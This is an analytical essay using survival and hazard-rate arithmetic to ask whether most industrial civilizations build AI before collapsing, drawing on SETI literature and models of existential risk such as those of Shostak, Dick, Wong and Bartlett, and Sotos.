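# Do most civilizations reach AI before they collapse? The argument from a short interval after industrialization

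## The question and the arithmetic of survival

An industrial civilization can develop both the science that leads to artificial intelligence and the means of ruining itself within a few centuries of building its first factories. The question is what share of all industrial civilizations, on Earth or elsewhere, build AI before they collapse. Nobody knows, but one argument that most do is that if AI follows industrialization within two or three centuries, as seems to be happening on Earth, a civilization has little time to destroy itself first. This argument depends on how long the danger lasts and how large it is each year, and nearly all the evidence about either comes from our own civilization.

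The question arose from an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake presented at a meeting in Green Bank, West Virginia, in 1961. In it, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by L, the average time each one communicates by radio. Prantzos (2020) points out in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* that L is not a civilization's total lifetime. L is also distinct from the chance of reaching AI, which is a share of civilizations rather than a length of time, and either can be large while the other is small.

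L can be short even when civilizations reach AI, and the radio astronomer Michael Garrett has described two ways this could happen. In Garrett (2024), *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter*, nearly all technical civilizations adopt AI and die of it, which gives an L of only 100 to 200 years. In Garrett (2025), *Blink and you'll miss it*, machine civilizations may last a very long time, but their technology changes so fast that other observers could detect them for a few decades at most. Conversely, a civilization that broadcast for ten thousand years and never built AI would lengthen the average L and lower the share that reach AI.

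### Industrialization, AI and collapse

The start of industrialization needs a definition that would fit a species without coal or cotton mills. *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), a paper on whether an earlier industrial civilization on Earth would have left traces in the rocks, defines a civilization as industrial when it can harness external energy sources at global scales. The paper puts the age of human industrial civilization at roughly 300 years, counting from the beginnings of mass production. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, say technological societies have existed for about 200 years. The earlier date fits the definition rather badly, since nobody was harnessing energy at global scales in the early eighteenth century. The choice of date changes the interval, meaning the time from a civilization's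 industrialization to its reaching AI, by as much as a century.

A civilization reaches AI when it builds machines that match its members at most intellectual work. On Earth, this is close to what Garrett calls artificial general intelligence, which matches human cognitive abilities, as opposed to superintelligence, which vastly surpasses them. The civilization counts as having reached AI whatever happens afterwards, even if the AI exterminates it ten years later.

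The order of events can be hard to determine, though. Garrett's 2024 paper also describes rival groups building AI into weapons and real-time defence decisions, so that a conflict escalates into nuclear war before any machine is superintelligent. This civilization reached AI before it fell if its machines matched their makers at most intellectual work. If they were narrower systems, it collapsed first, and the narrower AI was one of the causes.

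Collapse means a loss of industrial and scientific capacity deep enough to stop progress towards AI. It includes extinction, a permanent loss of industry among survivors, and a setback from which survivors or their descendants rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether the collapse of civilization would lead fairly directly to human extinction, and she treats the chance of indefinite technological stagnation as a separate question. Extinction and permanent stagnation have the same effect on the share of civilizations that reach AI, but a civilization that rebuilds may get another attempt.

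Published models count these outcomes differently, which matters to anyone borrowing their numbers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the economics of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. This definition excludes a three-century dark age followed by recovery, but it includes extermination by a fully capable AI, which happens after the civilization has reached AI. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates a milder and more frequent kind of collapse, in which a civilization keeps some fraction of its technology, lies dormant for up to about a century, and then grows again on partly replenished resources. A single century could hold a small chance of the permanent catastrophe and a much larger chance of this recoverable collapse.

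Not every civilization that avoids collapse will build AI. Garrett mentions moratoriums on dangerous technologies as one reason progress might level off for a time. A civilization that pauses and later resumes has a longer interval, so it is exposed to danger for longer. One that never resumes counts as failing to reach AI, even though it hasn't collapsed. The simplest arithmetic leaves out this possibility, on the assumption that every civilization that survives the interval builds AI and that a first collapse ends the attempt.

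The exposure window is the part of the interval in which a civilization can destroy itself, and it may be much shorter than the whole interval. Steam looms, for instance, threatened many livelihoods but not the survival of industry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that the risk may have been much lower in 1924 than it is today.

### From yearly risk to the chance of getting through

The "100-year flood" is a familiar risk of the same form. As the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, it is a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. A thousand years of records would contain about ten of them at irregular intervals, some no more than 15 years apart and others 150 years or more apart. A family with a 30-year mortgage on a house in that flood plain has a 26 percent chance of at least one such flood before it pays off the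 loan. The house stays dry only if it gets through all thirty years without one, and the chance of that is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.74. Adding up the thirty yearly risks would give 30 percent, which is too high.

The flood's yearly 1 percent is a hazard rate. For a civilization, the hazard rate is the probability per year of collapse, given that it has not yet collapsed. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes this condition in its engineering definition and gives "force of mortality" as another name for the hazard rate. For people, the hazard rate at age ninety is the share of living ninety-year-olds who die within the year. It is much higher than the share of all babies who will die at ninety, because most of them die earlier.

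Blanco and colleagues put the idea directly into their simulation. For every active year of a thousand-year run, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and if the number falls below the hazard rate, the civilization collapses. (It also collapses if it runs out of resources.)

The chance of surviving many such draws follows from multiplication. Let the hazard rates in successive years be h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. A civilization gets through the first year with probability 1 − h₁ and through the first two with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂). Its chance of getting through n years is

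S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term ln(1 − h) for each year. When h is small, ln(1 − h) is very nearly −h; for h = 0.01 it is −0.01005. So ln S is very nearly minus the sum of all the yearly hazard rates. That sum is the cumulative hazard, written H, and undoing the logarithm gives

S = e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. Cutting the years into months or days makes the risk in each slice smaller and the approximation closer. In the limit the formula is exact, and H is the area under a graph of the hazard rate against time. Engineers use this relation for the failure of equipment, as in IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the electrical engineers' association. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply it to the survival of civilization and call the same area "cumulative risk".

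Since S depends only on H, the timing of the danger within the window does not affect how many civilizations survive. Fifty years of risk at 0.1 percent a year followed by fifty at 1.9 percent gives H = 1, as does a century at a steady 1 percent.

When the hazard rate is a constant h over an exposure window of T years, the sum is H = hT. One percent a year for a hundred years gives H = 1 and S = e^(−1) = 0.368, so about 37 percent of civilizations survive. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times gives nearly the same result, 36.6 percent. NIST's *Exponential*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the same example in hours instead of years. At a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, 63.2 percent of units have failed by hour 100.

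Some civilizations survive a hundred years of 1 percent annual risk. The risks don't add up to 100 percent because each year's risk applies only to the civilizations that remain. If a thousand civilizations enter the window together, ten collapse in the first year. After fifty years about 605 remain, and about six collapse the following year. After a hundred years about 366 remain, and fewer than four collapse each year.

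The total of 100 percent means that there is an average of one flood per century. Over many centuries, about 37 percent have no such flood, another 37 percent have exactly one, and the remaining 26 percent have two or more. The centuries with several floods offset those with none, which keeps the average at one. A civilization that needs an unbroken run to reach AI makes it only if no such disaster occurs along the way, as in the centuries without a flood.

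The Transhumanism scenario in Blanco and colleagues provides a check on this arithmetic. Its resources cannot run out within the thousand years, so only the random draw can cause a collapse. The hazard rate is 0.05 percent a year, so H is 0.5 and the formula gives 61 percent survival. In the simulation, roughly two thirds of 200 runs avoided collapse, and chance alone can easily produce that difference from 61 percent with so few runs. The modellers chose the hazard rate to suit the scenario's story, not from data, so the agreement supports the arithmetic but gives no information about the actual risk.

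A constant hazard rate is surely a simplification. Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, assume one for the lifetimes of intelligences across the Galaxy, including artificial ones, but they give reasons to doubt it. The rate might fall with age, because a species that has lasted a long time has presumably developed traits that help it last longer, or it might rise, because a species' capacity for self-destruction grows with its technology. They keep the constant rate because it is the simplest workable choice and because it describes the life spans of fossil families (biological groups above the level of the genus) fairly well out to 400 million years. This is weak support for applying it to industrial species, and they acknowledge that intelligences need not follow the fossil pattern. However, S = e^(−H) also holds when the rate changes. A constant rate only makes H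 easy to compute, and, as NIST notes, one can approximate any changing rate by a series of short constant stretches.

### The break-even rate

"Most" means more than half, so the natural threshold is the constant hazard rate at which exactly half of civilizations reach AI. Setting e^(−hT) equal to one half and taking logarithms gives hT = ln 2, and hence

break-even rate = ln 2 / T ≈ 0.693 / T.

The break-even rate is the yearly risk of collapse at which a civilization has an even chance of surviving the exposure window. It is 0.69 percent, or about one chance in 144, for a window of 100 years, 0.35 percent for 200 years, and 0.23 percent for 300 years. Most civilizations survive the window only if their yearly risk is below this rate. Halving the window doubles the break-even rate, and for a given hazard rate this is all that a short interval contributes to the argument.

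Reliability engineering uses the same relationship to calculate a lifetime from a failure rate. NIST gives the median lifetime, the time by which half of all units have failed, as ln 2 divided by the failure rate. A civilization's break-even rate is therefore the rate at which its median lifetime equals its exposure window.

Kipping and colleagues report that the approximate lifetimes of past human civilizations fit a constant hazard rate with a mean lifetime of 336 years. That corresponds to a rate of about 0.3 percent a year and a median lifetime of 233 years. At this rate, 55 percent of civilizations would survive two centuries, but only 41 percent would survive three. The figure should not be read as an estimate of the risk to an industrial civilization, because they say their sample is neither representative nor unbiased, and because a state or culture can fall without its neighbours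 losing their technology. If the hazard rate is near 0.3 percent a year, however, whether most civilizations reach AI depends on whether they are exposed for two centuries or three.

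## The case that most civilizations reach AI

The view that a civilization builds AI soon after it industrializes comes mostly from writers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). They asked what sort of intelligence a telescope might find and concluded that it would probably be a machine. They give reasons to expect a short interval between industrialization and AI but say very little about the chance of surviving it. The conclusion that most civilizations reach AI also requires that most survive that interval.

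### From radio to AI in a few centuries

Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, has made this argument many times. In *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care* (2009), he reasons that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it invents the technology for communication, so searches that concentrate on habitable planets may be chasing "a very short-lived prey". A news article about this work, *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010), quotes his estimate that a society able to contact others across space is "at most only a few hundred years away" from the change to AI.

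This estimate is based on human history. Wall (2016), in *Electronic E.T.*, reports a talk in which Shostak noted that humans invented radio around 1900 and the computer in 1945. Shostak said AI might take until 2100, 2150 or 2250, but "It doesn't matter", because any society that invents radio will have invented its own successors within a few centuries. Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* quotes a shorter timetable from Shostak, in which computers come within fifty years of radio and AI probably follows fifty to a hundred years later.

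The philosopher Susan Schneider's "short window observation", as reported by Gizmodo, is that by the time a society can transmit radio signals, it is probably close to upgrading its own biology. In *Alien minds* (2015), she concludes that the most sophisticated civilizations will be postbiological, that is, forms of AI. In her Nautilus essay *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), she says the transition may take "only a few hundred years" and acknowledges that humanity is the only example we have.

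The British cosmologist Martin Rees gives a similar figure in *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (Nautilus, 2015). He thinks inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within one or two more centuries and then keep evolving for billions of years. In his view, a search would therefore be very unlikely to catch another species in the "brief sliver of time" before the same thing happened to it. Rees says people mostly disagree about how fast the change will happen, and even the cautious ones expect it within centuries.

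Shostak and Schneider measure the time to AI from radio, which on Earth came more than a century after James Watt's first commercial steam engines. Shostak's shorter estimate of 100 to 150 years from radio to AI therefore puts AI roughly 225 to 275 years after industrialization began. If AI arrived only in 2250, the interval would be nearly five centuries.

### Machines could prevail even if few civilizations reach AI

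Shostak, Schneider and Rees conclude that most of the intelligence in the universe, or most of what we could detect, is artificial. This could be true even if nearly every civilization collapsed before reaching AI, because the few that succeeded would leave machines that last much longer.

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) compares about a thousand years of biological technological civilization with a billion years of machine intelligence, and infers that only one civilization in a million is biological. His calculation assumes that every civilization makes the transition to AI. If only one in a thousand did, a thousand civilizations would have a million years of biological existence between them, and the one that reached AI would have a billion years as a machine civilization. Machine civilizations would still outnumber biological ones by a thousand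 to one at a typical moment.

De Visscher (2020) builds such failures into the Drake equation in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*. The model treats AI as an extra step, as difficult as developing interstellar communication, which it assumes between 1 and 100 percent of intelligent species achieve. It draws random values for all the factors at least 100,000 times. In the main scenario, biological civilizations have a median lifetime of 1,000 years and artificial ones a million. AI dominated the Galaxy in 48 percent of the draws and biological intelligence in 16 percent, and the Galaxy had neither in the rest.

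These percentages depend partly on De Visscher's counting rule, under which AI dominates whenever the expected number of AIs in the Galaxy is above one, however many biological civilizations there are. In another scenario, biological civilizations last as long as artificial ones and are about a hundred times as numerous, yet AI still "dominates" more often, by 48 percent to 29. De Visscher justifies the rule by arguing that machines would spread faster. Even without it, the two kinds of intelligence are about equally common in the main scenario, because machines' longer lifetimes roughly offset the far smaller number of species that produce AI.

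Schneider's conclusion is also compatible with frequent collapse, because it concerns only the most advanced civilizations, which are by definition among the survivors. Similarly, nearly everyone over ninety has retired, and this would be true even if few people lived long enough to retire. Schneider comes close to saying this in a UConn Today interview, *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA*, when she suggests that the older civilizations might be vastly smarter than us "insofar as they survived their technological maturity".

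*SETI's blind spot* (2026) is also about detection, and relates how long a civilization stays detectable to how fast its technology grows. A civilization stays detectable for about 500 years if its technology doubles every 25 years, and for about 100 years if it doubles every five. A civilization may be flourishing when it is no longer detectable, so these figures can't be read as survival times.

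### The missing premise

Dick's case for a postbiological universe has three premises: extraterrestrial civilizations could be billions of years old, a technological civilization lasts more than a century and probably much longer, and cultural evolution eventually produces something beyond biological intelligence. He explicitly says that we do not live in a postbiological universe if the lifetime L of a technological civilization is shorter than the few hundred years it needs to design and build intelligent machines.

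This treats L as though every civilization lasted equally long. If civilizations face a constant yearly risk of 1 percent, their average lifetime is 100 years, but 8 percent of them survive for 250 years and could build AI. That might be enough for a postbiological universe. But for most civilizations to reach AI, the average lifetime must be longer than the interval, because a minority of long-lived civilizations pulls the average above the median. If the yearly risk is constant, the average must be at least 1.44 times the interval, or about 360 years for an interval of 250.

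Dick's reasons for expecting civilizations to last a long time are fairly weak. One is that civilization on Earth as a whole has survived five millennia of setbacks, but for nearly all of that time nobody could have destroyed it. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 70 percent chance that civilization lasts another five centuries, which implies about a 0.07 percent risk of it ending each year if the risk is constant.

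The book chapter *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck* (Shostak, 2009) comes closest to the full argument, but it sets AI aside, treating its effects as unpredictable. A civilization enters the bottleneck when it has powerful weapons but still lives on one small patch of territory. It leaves by settling nearby space, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Because the bottleneck lasts only one or two hundred years, Shostak expects many civilizations, "possibly even most", to get through.

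The chapter gives no yearly risk, and the length of the bottleneck alone doesn't show how many civilizations survive it. Shostak himself describes an estimate by Guillermo Lemarchand that humanity will be in a precarious position for the next 150 to 200 years. Lemarchand concluded that we have a high probability of going extinct in that time unless we change our social behaviour. The two roughly agree about the length of the danger but draw opposite conclusions from it. For a bottleneck of 200 years, Shostak's "most" is right only if the yearly risk is below 0.35 percent.

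With a premise about risk added, the argument for AI runs as follows:

1. An industrial civilization that avoids collapse becomes able to build AI about 250 years after it industrializes, as seems to be happening on Earth.
2. Other industrial civilizations develop at about the same pace.
3. Civilizations that become able to build AI do build it.
4. The cumulative hazard over the interval is below 0.69. For a constant hazard rate over 250 years, this means less than 0.28 percent a year.
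5. So more than half of industrial civilizations survive the interval.
6. So more than half of them reach AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the SETI writers mostly defend the premises about pace. Their only evidence that other civilizations develop as fast as ours is our own case. That is some evidence, since we have no particular reason to think humans are unusually quick, but we can't learn from one case how much the interval between industrialization and AI varies.

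Dick supports the claim that survivors build AI with what he calls the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He argues that societies that pass up greater intelligence put themselves at risk, because knowledge gives an advantage over rivals. He accepts that moral objections could slow this improvement, but expects them to lose their force over the longer term. This reply supports his own conclusion better than it supports the claim that most civilizations reach AI before they collapse. Over billions of years there is time for the objections to fade, but a civilization that delays AI could collapse in the meantime. At a yearly collapse risk of 0.5 percent, a hundred-year delay would eliminate 39 percent of the civilizations that would otherwise have reached AI.

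Some surviving civilizations might also never build AI. If a fifth of survivors permanently refuse to, more than 62.5 percent of civilizations must survive for most to reach AI. Over 250 years, this lowers the break-even risk of collapse from 0.28 to 0.19 percent a year.

### Constant risk over the whole interval

The case depends heavily on the premise about risk. The shares in the table come from the survival formula in the previous section, e^(−H), and show how many civilizations reach AI if the risk of collapse is the same in every year of the interval and every survivor builds AI.

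| Yearly risk of collapse | Interval of 200 years | Interval of 250 years | Interval of 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 78% | 74% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 29% | 22% |
| 1% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| **Break-even rate** | **0.35%** | **0.28%** | **0.23%** |

If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2 percent or less, most civilizations reach AI whichever interval one chooses, but at 0.5 percent or more, most do not. At 1 percent, eleven out of twelve civilizations collapse before reaching AI if the interval is 250 years.

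A short interval helps a great deal. If AI took 2,000 years to develop, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent would mean that only 14 percent of civilizations survived long enough to build it, compared with 78 percent if it took 250 years. But a short interval cannot make up for a high yearly risk, and the plausible range of yearly risks is much wider than the range of 200 to 300 years for the interval.

By the same arithmetic, the date of AI affects how many civilizations survive to build it. Shostak remarks that the date doesn't matter, and it hardly does for the prevalence of machines, since 150 years is very short compared with a billion. But moving AI from 2100 to 2250 adds 150 years in which a civilization could collapse first. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, 14 percent of the civilizations still standing in 2100 would collapse before 2250. At 0.5 percent, 53 percent would.

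### A late start to the danger

The table probably understates the chance that a civilization reaches AI, because it assumes the same danger in the first industrial decade as in the last. Early industrial societies had no weapon or technology capable of ending industry everywhere. Sotos (2017) notes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that only a small number of people have so far been able to end Earth's technical civilization.

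The survival formula should therefore use the exposure window rather than the whole interval. Shostak's bottleneck already covers only this window, since it begins with powerful weapons, not the first factories. If the danger on Earth began with the atomic bombs of 1945, we have been exposed for about 80 of the roughly 250 years in the interval, and the other 170 contribute almost nothing to H.

Excluding the safe decades from the 250-year window reduces exposure to 80 years. The break-even rate is then 0.693 / 80, or 0.87 percent a year, about three times the rate for the full window. At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the share of civilizations that reach AI rises from 29 to 67 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, it rises from 8 to 45 percent, and at 2 percent, from less than 1 percent to 20 percent.

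This still works if the early period carries some risk. Natural disasters add very little. Dick cites an estimate that an asteroid or comet impact serious enough to bring down civilization might occur once in 300,000 years, which is a chance of less than 0.1 percent over 250 years. Suppose other causes of collapse add up to 0.05 percent a year during the first 170 years. That uses 0.085 of the 0.693 available, so the risk over the last 80 years can still be 0.76 percent a year.

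Under this repair, the early decades are safe, so their number no longer matters. A species that spent 600 years on steam and clockwork, then took 80 years to get from its first nuclear weapon to AI, would have the same chance of reaching AI as one that took 250 years in total with the same 80-year gap. The short interval after industrialization matters only because it limits the length of the exposure window. A defender of the argument needs a short gap between the technology that can end a civilization and the technology that can match its members' minds.

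We have some reason to expect a short gap, because nuclear weapons and electronic computers both need advanced physics, precise manufacturing and a rich industrial state, and on Earth they arrived at almost the same time. But the timing could easily differ elsewhere. A species might discover fission a century before it made a useful computer, or build computers first because its planet had so little uranium. In the first case, exposure would last 180 years, which would lower the break-even rate to 0.39 percent.

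Even if the danger of collapse starts late, it may still grow with technology. The argument depends on the average rate of collapse over the exposure window, and that average may well be high because the window covers the most technologically advanced years.

If the danger lasts the full 250 years, most civilizations will reach AI only if the yearly risk of collapse is below 0.28 percent, or about one in 360. If it lasts 80 years, the limit is 0.87 percent, or about one in 115. That is still a high risk, since at that rate a civilization would have a 58 percent chance of collapsing in any given century. If "most" means nine civilizations out of ten, the limit falls to 0.13 percent a year for 80 years, or 0.04 percent for 250. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, a bare majority would reach AI only if the exposure window were shorter than 69 years, which, counting from 1945, would have required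 AI to arrive by 2014.

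## The case that growing destructive power stops most of them

Fast technological progress also supports the opposite conclusion, that most civilizations collapse before they reach AI. If each generation of technology makes a civilization easier to destroy, the decades just before AI are the most dangerous in its history, so most civilizations could fail even if the interval is short. Astronomers have held versions of this view since Drake proposed his equation, but models of how the danger might grow came much later.

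### From weapons to burnout

The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published one version of this argument in 1961. In a passage quoted in Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part VII*, he attributes technical progress largely to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life". He thought the first leads to total destruction and the second to biological or mental degeneration "if they are not controlled in time", so minds like ours probably arise in many places but last only a limited time. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes him as saying that progress inevitably ends this way, which is stronger than his own wording. It attributes a similar proposal to a 1966 work by Carl Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii.

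Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, describes a hectic, competitive stage of development that leads into crises, and adds that "Many civilizations may terminate here." In the paper's survival calculation, weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years, and each replacement could upset the balance between rival powers. If each transition has a 10 percent chance of starting a war, the chance of unbroken peace falls below one half after 46 years. That is a constant risk of 1.5 percent a year, at which only 30 percent of civilizations would avoid war for 80 years. Von Hoerner offered the 10 percent only as an example, and a war need not end industry. The 53 years since 1973 without a war between the superpowers don't refute that figure, because they would still have had a 45 percent chance of avoiding one.

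The paper's other early crisis is population growth. The world's growth rate had been rising in proportion to the population, and a curve with that property reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Hoerner's fit put that date in 2026, and he expected some drastic change to come first. The change came without a collapse, as the growth rate has more than halved since the late 1960s. The population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

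Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, apply the same kind of curve to civilizations in general. They start from research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that a city's wages, patents, crime and energy use grow faster than its population N. Such quantities rise as N^β, with β about 1.2 for several of them, so a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much. The growth equation has the form

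dN/dt = aN^β − bN,

where the first term is the growth that the city's resources can pay for and the second is the cost of maintaining the people already there. When β is above 1 and the city is large enough, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Resources run out before then, and the city collapses unless some innovation changes a or b and restarts the curve. The restart only buys time. The amount is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so a larger population needs innovations more often.

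Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one city. Crises would eventually arrive faster than the civilization could innovate, and a single missed innovation would bring it down, which they call "asymptotic burnout". A civilization that foresees this can escape by giving up growth for stability, which they call "homeostatic awakening". They cite small-scale precedents, including the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals and the reduction of nuclear arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. Either outcome could keep a civilization from reaching AI, since one that gives up growth might also give up building intelligent machines.

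The formula, however, gives little reason to expect burnout within the interval. At β = 1.2, doubling the population shortens the time between crises by only 13 percent, and shortening it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many people. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, which would shorten the time by about a third. Wong and Bartlett think β could rise above 2 if exchanges between artificial agents come to dominate the flow of information. The time between crises would then shrink to zero by a fixed date, but agents numerous and capable enough to cause this would probably arrive with AI or after it. If our civilization collapsed today, Wong and Bartlett would date the burnout to 1,000 to 10,000 years after the first cities or writing, or about 100,000 years after language. These ranges are too wide to show whether burnout comes before or after AI, and Wong and Bartlett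 acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object to drawing conclusions about civilizations from data about cities. The city data also vary. Crime in Indian cities, for example, has an average β of 0.87, so it grows more slowly than population. Wong and Bartlett mention Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá as cities that succumbed to shocks, but Jackson and Criado-Perez reply that neighbouring or successor societies absorbed the resources and knowledge of all three. They also expect governments to learn from other countries' crises and to use AI to spot dangerous growth earlier. They aim to show only that continued growth has a non-negligible chance, which is enough to challenge burnout as an explanation for why we see no aliens, but not to show that most civilizations avoid burnout.

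### How many people could end a civilization

Sotos's model describes the danger of destructive power spreading from a few governments to many people. It has two parameters. E is the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) able to end civilization, and P is the probability per year that a given actor does so, deliberately or by accident.

The chance that one actor does nothing catastrophic in a year is 1 − P. If the actors are independent, the chance that all E of them do nothing is that number multiplied by itself E times, or (1 − P)^E. Over y years, the civilization survives with probability

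(1 − P)^(Ey).

The first catastrophic act always ends it. When P is small, the hazard rate is very nearly EP, and the median lifetime is ln 2 divided by it:

median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (EP).

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifetime of at least 1,000 years, each leader's P must be no more than 0.035 percent a year. If E rose to 10,000, P would have to be 5,000 times smaller to keep the same median. This is the strongest part of the case for early collapse, because a new technology could multiply E by thousands within a few decades, and nobody knows how to make people thousands of times less likely to misuse it.

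To estimate how high E could go, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers in one broad area of biotechnology. About 1.56 million different author names appeared on these papers over eight years, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. Sotos has no comparable estimate for P, so he tries a range of values. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilization, the hazard rate would be 1.8 percent per year and the median lifetime 38 years. At one in a hundred million, the median would be 385 years. Sotos uses values like these to predict that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries.

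The author count gives the number of trained people who might acquire the means to end civilization if a future technology supplied them. Sotos says far fewer people have the relevant practical skills today, and even they lack the means. The prediction therefore depends on a technology that doesn't yet exist as well as on a guess about P. With 180,000 capable people and an exposure window of 80 years, most civilizations would reach AI only if P were below about one in 21 million. I see no way to tell from the author count whether a civilization's P would be that low.

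Sotos set out to generalize a 2013 model by Cooper, which gives civilizations a mean lifetime of 8,000 years. Cooper's model starts with ten billion people, grows the population by 2 percent a year, and gives each person a one-in-ten-million chance per year of carrying out an attack that kills about half the population. As Sotos describes them, these settings imply about a thousand attacks a year at the start, and Sotos's formula would give such a civilization a median lifetime of about six hours.

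The results differ so much because the two models end at different points. Sotos's ends with the first catastrophic act, whereas Cooper's ends when fewer than 4,000 people remain. As Cooper's population shrinks, so does the number of potential attackers. At 300,000 people, an attack comes about once in 33 years, and in that time the population nearly doubles, which makes up the loss. The population could stay near that level for thousands of years, but its industry would have collapsed almost at once. Cooper's 8,000 years is the time to extinction, so it is no reason to expect civilizations to reach AI.

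Sotos also lets the number of capable actors grow. If E starts at E₀ and grows at a rate r, the total exposure after y years is E₀(e^(ry) − 1)/r instead of E₀y. Setting the two exposures equal converts a median lifetime M, calculated for a constant E, into a shorter one:

new median = ln(1 + rM) / r.

With M = 600 years and growth of 1 percent a year, this gives ln(7)/0.01, or about 195 years, which Sotos reports as approximately 190. Growth of 2 percent would cut it to 128 years. Sotos trusts this version only over short periods, because steady growth soon makes E absurdly large. At 2 percent a year, E would multiply by nearly 500 million in a thousand years.

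### A hazard that grows every year

The same calculation works for any danger that grows steadily, whatever its source. Let the hazard rate be h₀ at the start of the interval and grow continuously at a rate g, so that after t years it is h₀e^(gt). The cumulative hazard over T years is the area under this curve:

H = ∫₀ᵀ h₀e^(gt) dt = h₀(e^(gT) − 1) / g.

Suppose the risk begins at 0.01 percent a year and grows by 2 percent a year. It reaches 0.55 percent after 200 years, 1.5 percent after 250, and 4 percent after 300. The first two rows of the table compare this growing risk with a constant risk of 0.2 percent a year. The last two rows instead fix the yearly risk at the end of the interval.

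| Yearly risk of collapse | Reach AI after 200 years | Reach AI after 250 years | Reach AI after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.01%, grows 2% a year | 76% | 48% | 13% |
| Constant 0.2% | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| Grows 2% a year, ends at 1% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Constant 1% | 14% | 8% | 5% |

If the risk grows from a fixed starting point, the length of the interval matters much more. Extending it from 200 to 300 years lowers the chance of reaching AI before collapse by 12 percentage points under a constant annual risk of 0.2 percent, but by 63 points under the growing risk. A civilization that takes 200 years does better under the growing risk than the constant one, because it reaches AI before the risk is highest, but one that takes 300 years does much worse. Over 250 years, half of the cumulative hazard falls in the last 35, so a modest delay near the end does far more harm than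 the same delay near the beginning.

Growth has the opposite effect if we take the present risk as given. Suppose our yearly risk of collapse is 1 percent, and AI arrives 250 years after industrialization with the risk at that level. If the risk was always 1 percent, only 8 percent of civilizations like ours would get this far. If it has grown by 2 percent a year, it began at 0.007 percent, and 61 percent would get this far. So among people who agree on today's risk, those who think it has been growing have reason to be more optimistic about the whole interval than those who think it was always this high.

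The formula also shows why the third row hardly changes with the interval. In terms of the final hazard rate h_T, it is H = h_T(1 − e^(−gT))/g, which is close to h_T/g once the growth has gone on long enough. A risk that has grown by 2 percent a year therefore adds up to about the same total as 50 years at its final level, however long it had been growing. At least half of civilizations get through if the final rate is no higher than 1.4 percent a year. As when the danger starts late, most of the exposure falls in the last few decades, but here the risk rises gradually.

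I think the second reading is more useful for our own case, because the evidence about today's risk is poor but still better than any we have about a typical civilization's first industrial decade. However, it helps only if AI arrives soon. If AI is still 50 years away when the annual risk reaches 1 percent, and the risk keeps growing by 2 percent a year, a civilization has a 42 percent chance of surviving until then. If the risk stays at 1 percent, the chance is 61 percent.

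None of this shows that risk grows exponentially. Blanco and colleagues cite the choice between burnout and awakening as a reason to model repeated collapses, but they keep the hazard rate fixed within each scenario. How fast a civilization used up its resources was one of the two settings that mattered most in their simulations, and it has no simple connection to the number of people with dangerous technology.

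### Independent actors and missing defences

Sotos multiplies the actors' separate chances of restraint, which is correct only if they act independently. Suppose a thousand actors each have a 0.1 percent chance of doing something catastrophic this year. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent if they are independent, but only 0.1 percent if they would all act in the same crisis and at no other time. Real actors are probably in between, because they live through the same wars and political upheavals. For a given average P, the hazard rate is then lower than EP. The model also gives every actor the same P, which is surely wrong.

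Defences matter more. Sotos allows for them by not counting an actor towards E if its attack would fail, but the version in which E grows assumes that defences never catch up. He expects them to lag because a defence against one technology may not work against the next, and because a defence is useless until people have built it, distributed it and decided in time to use it. These are good reasons to expect periods of danger, but they don't show that the danger keeps rising, because a civilization could get better at all of these tasks, particularly if it spends some of its growing wealth on safety.

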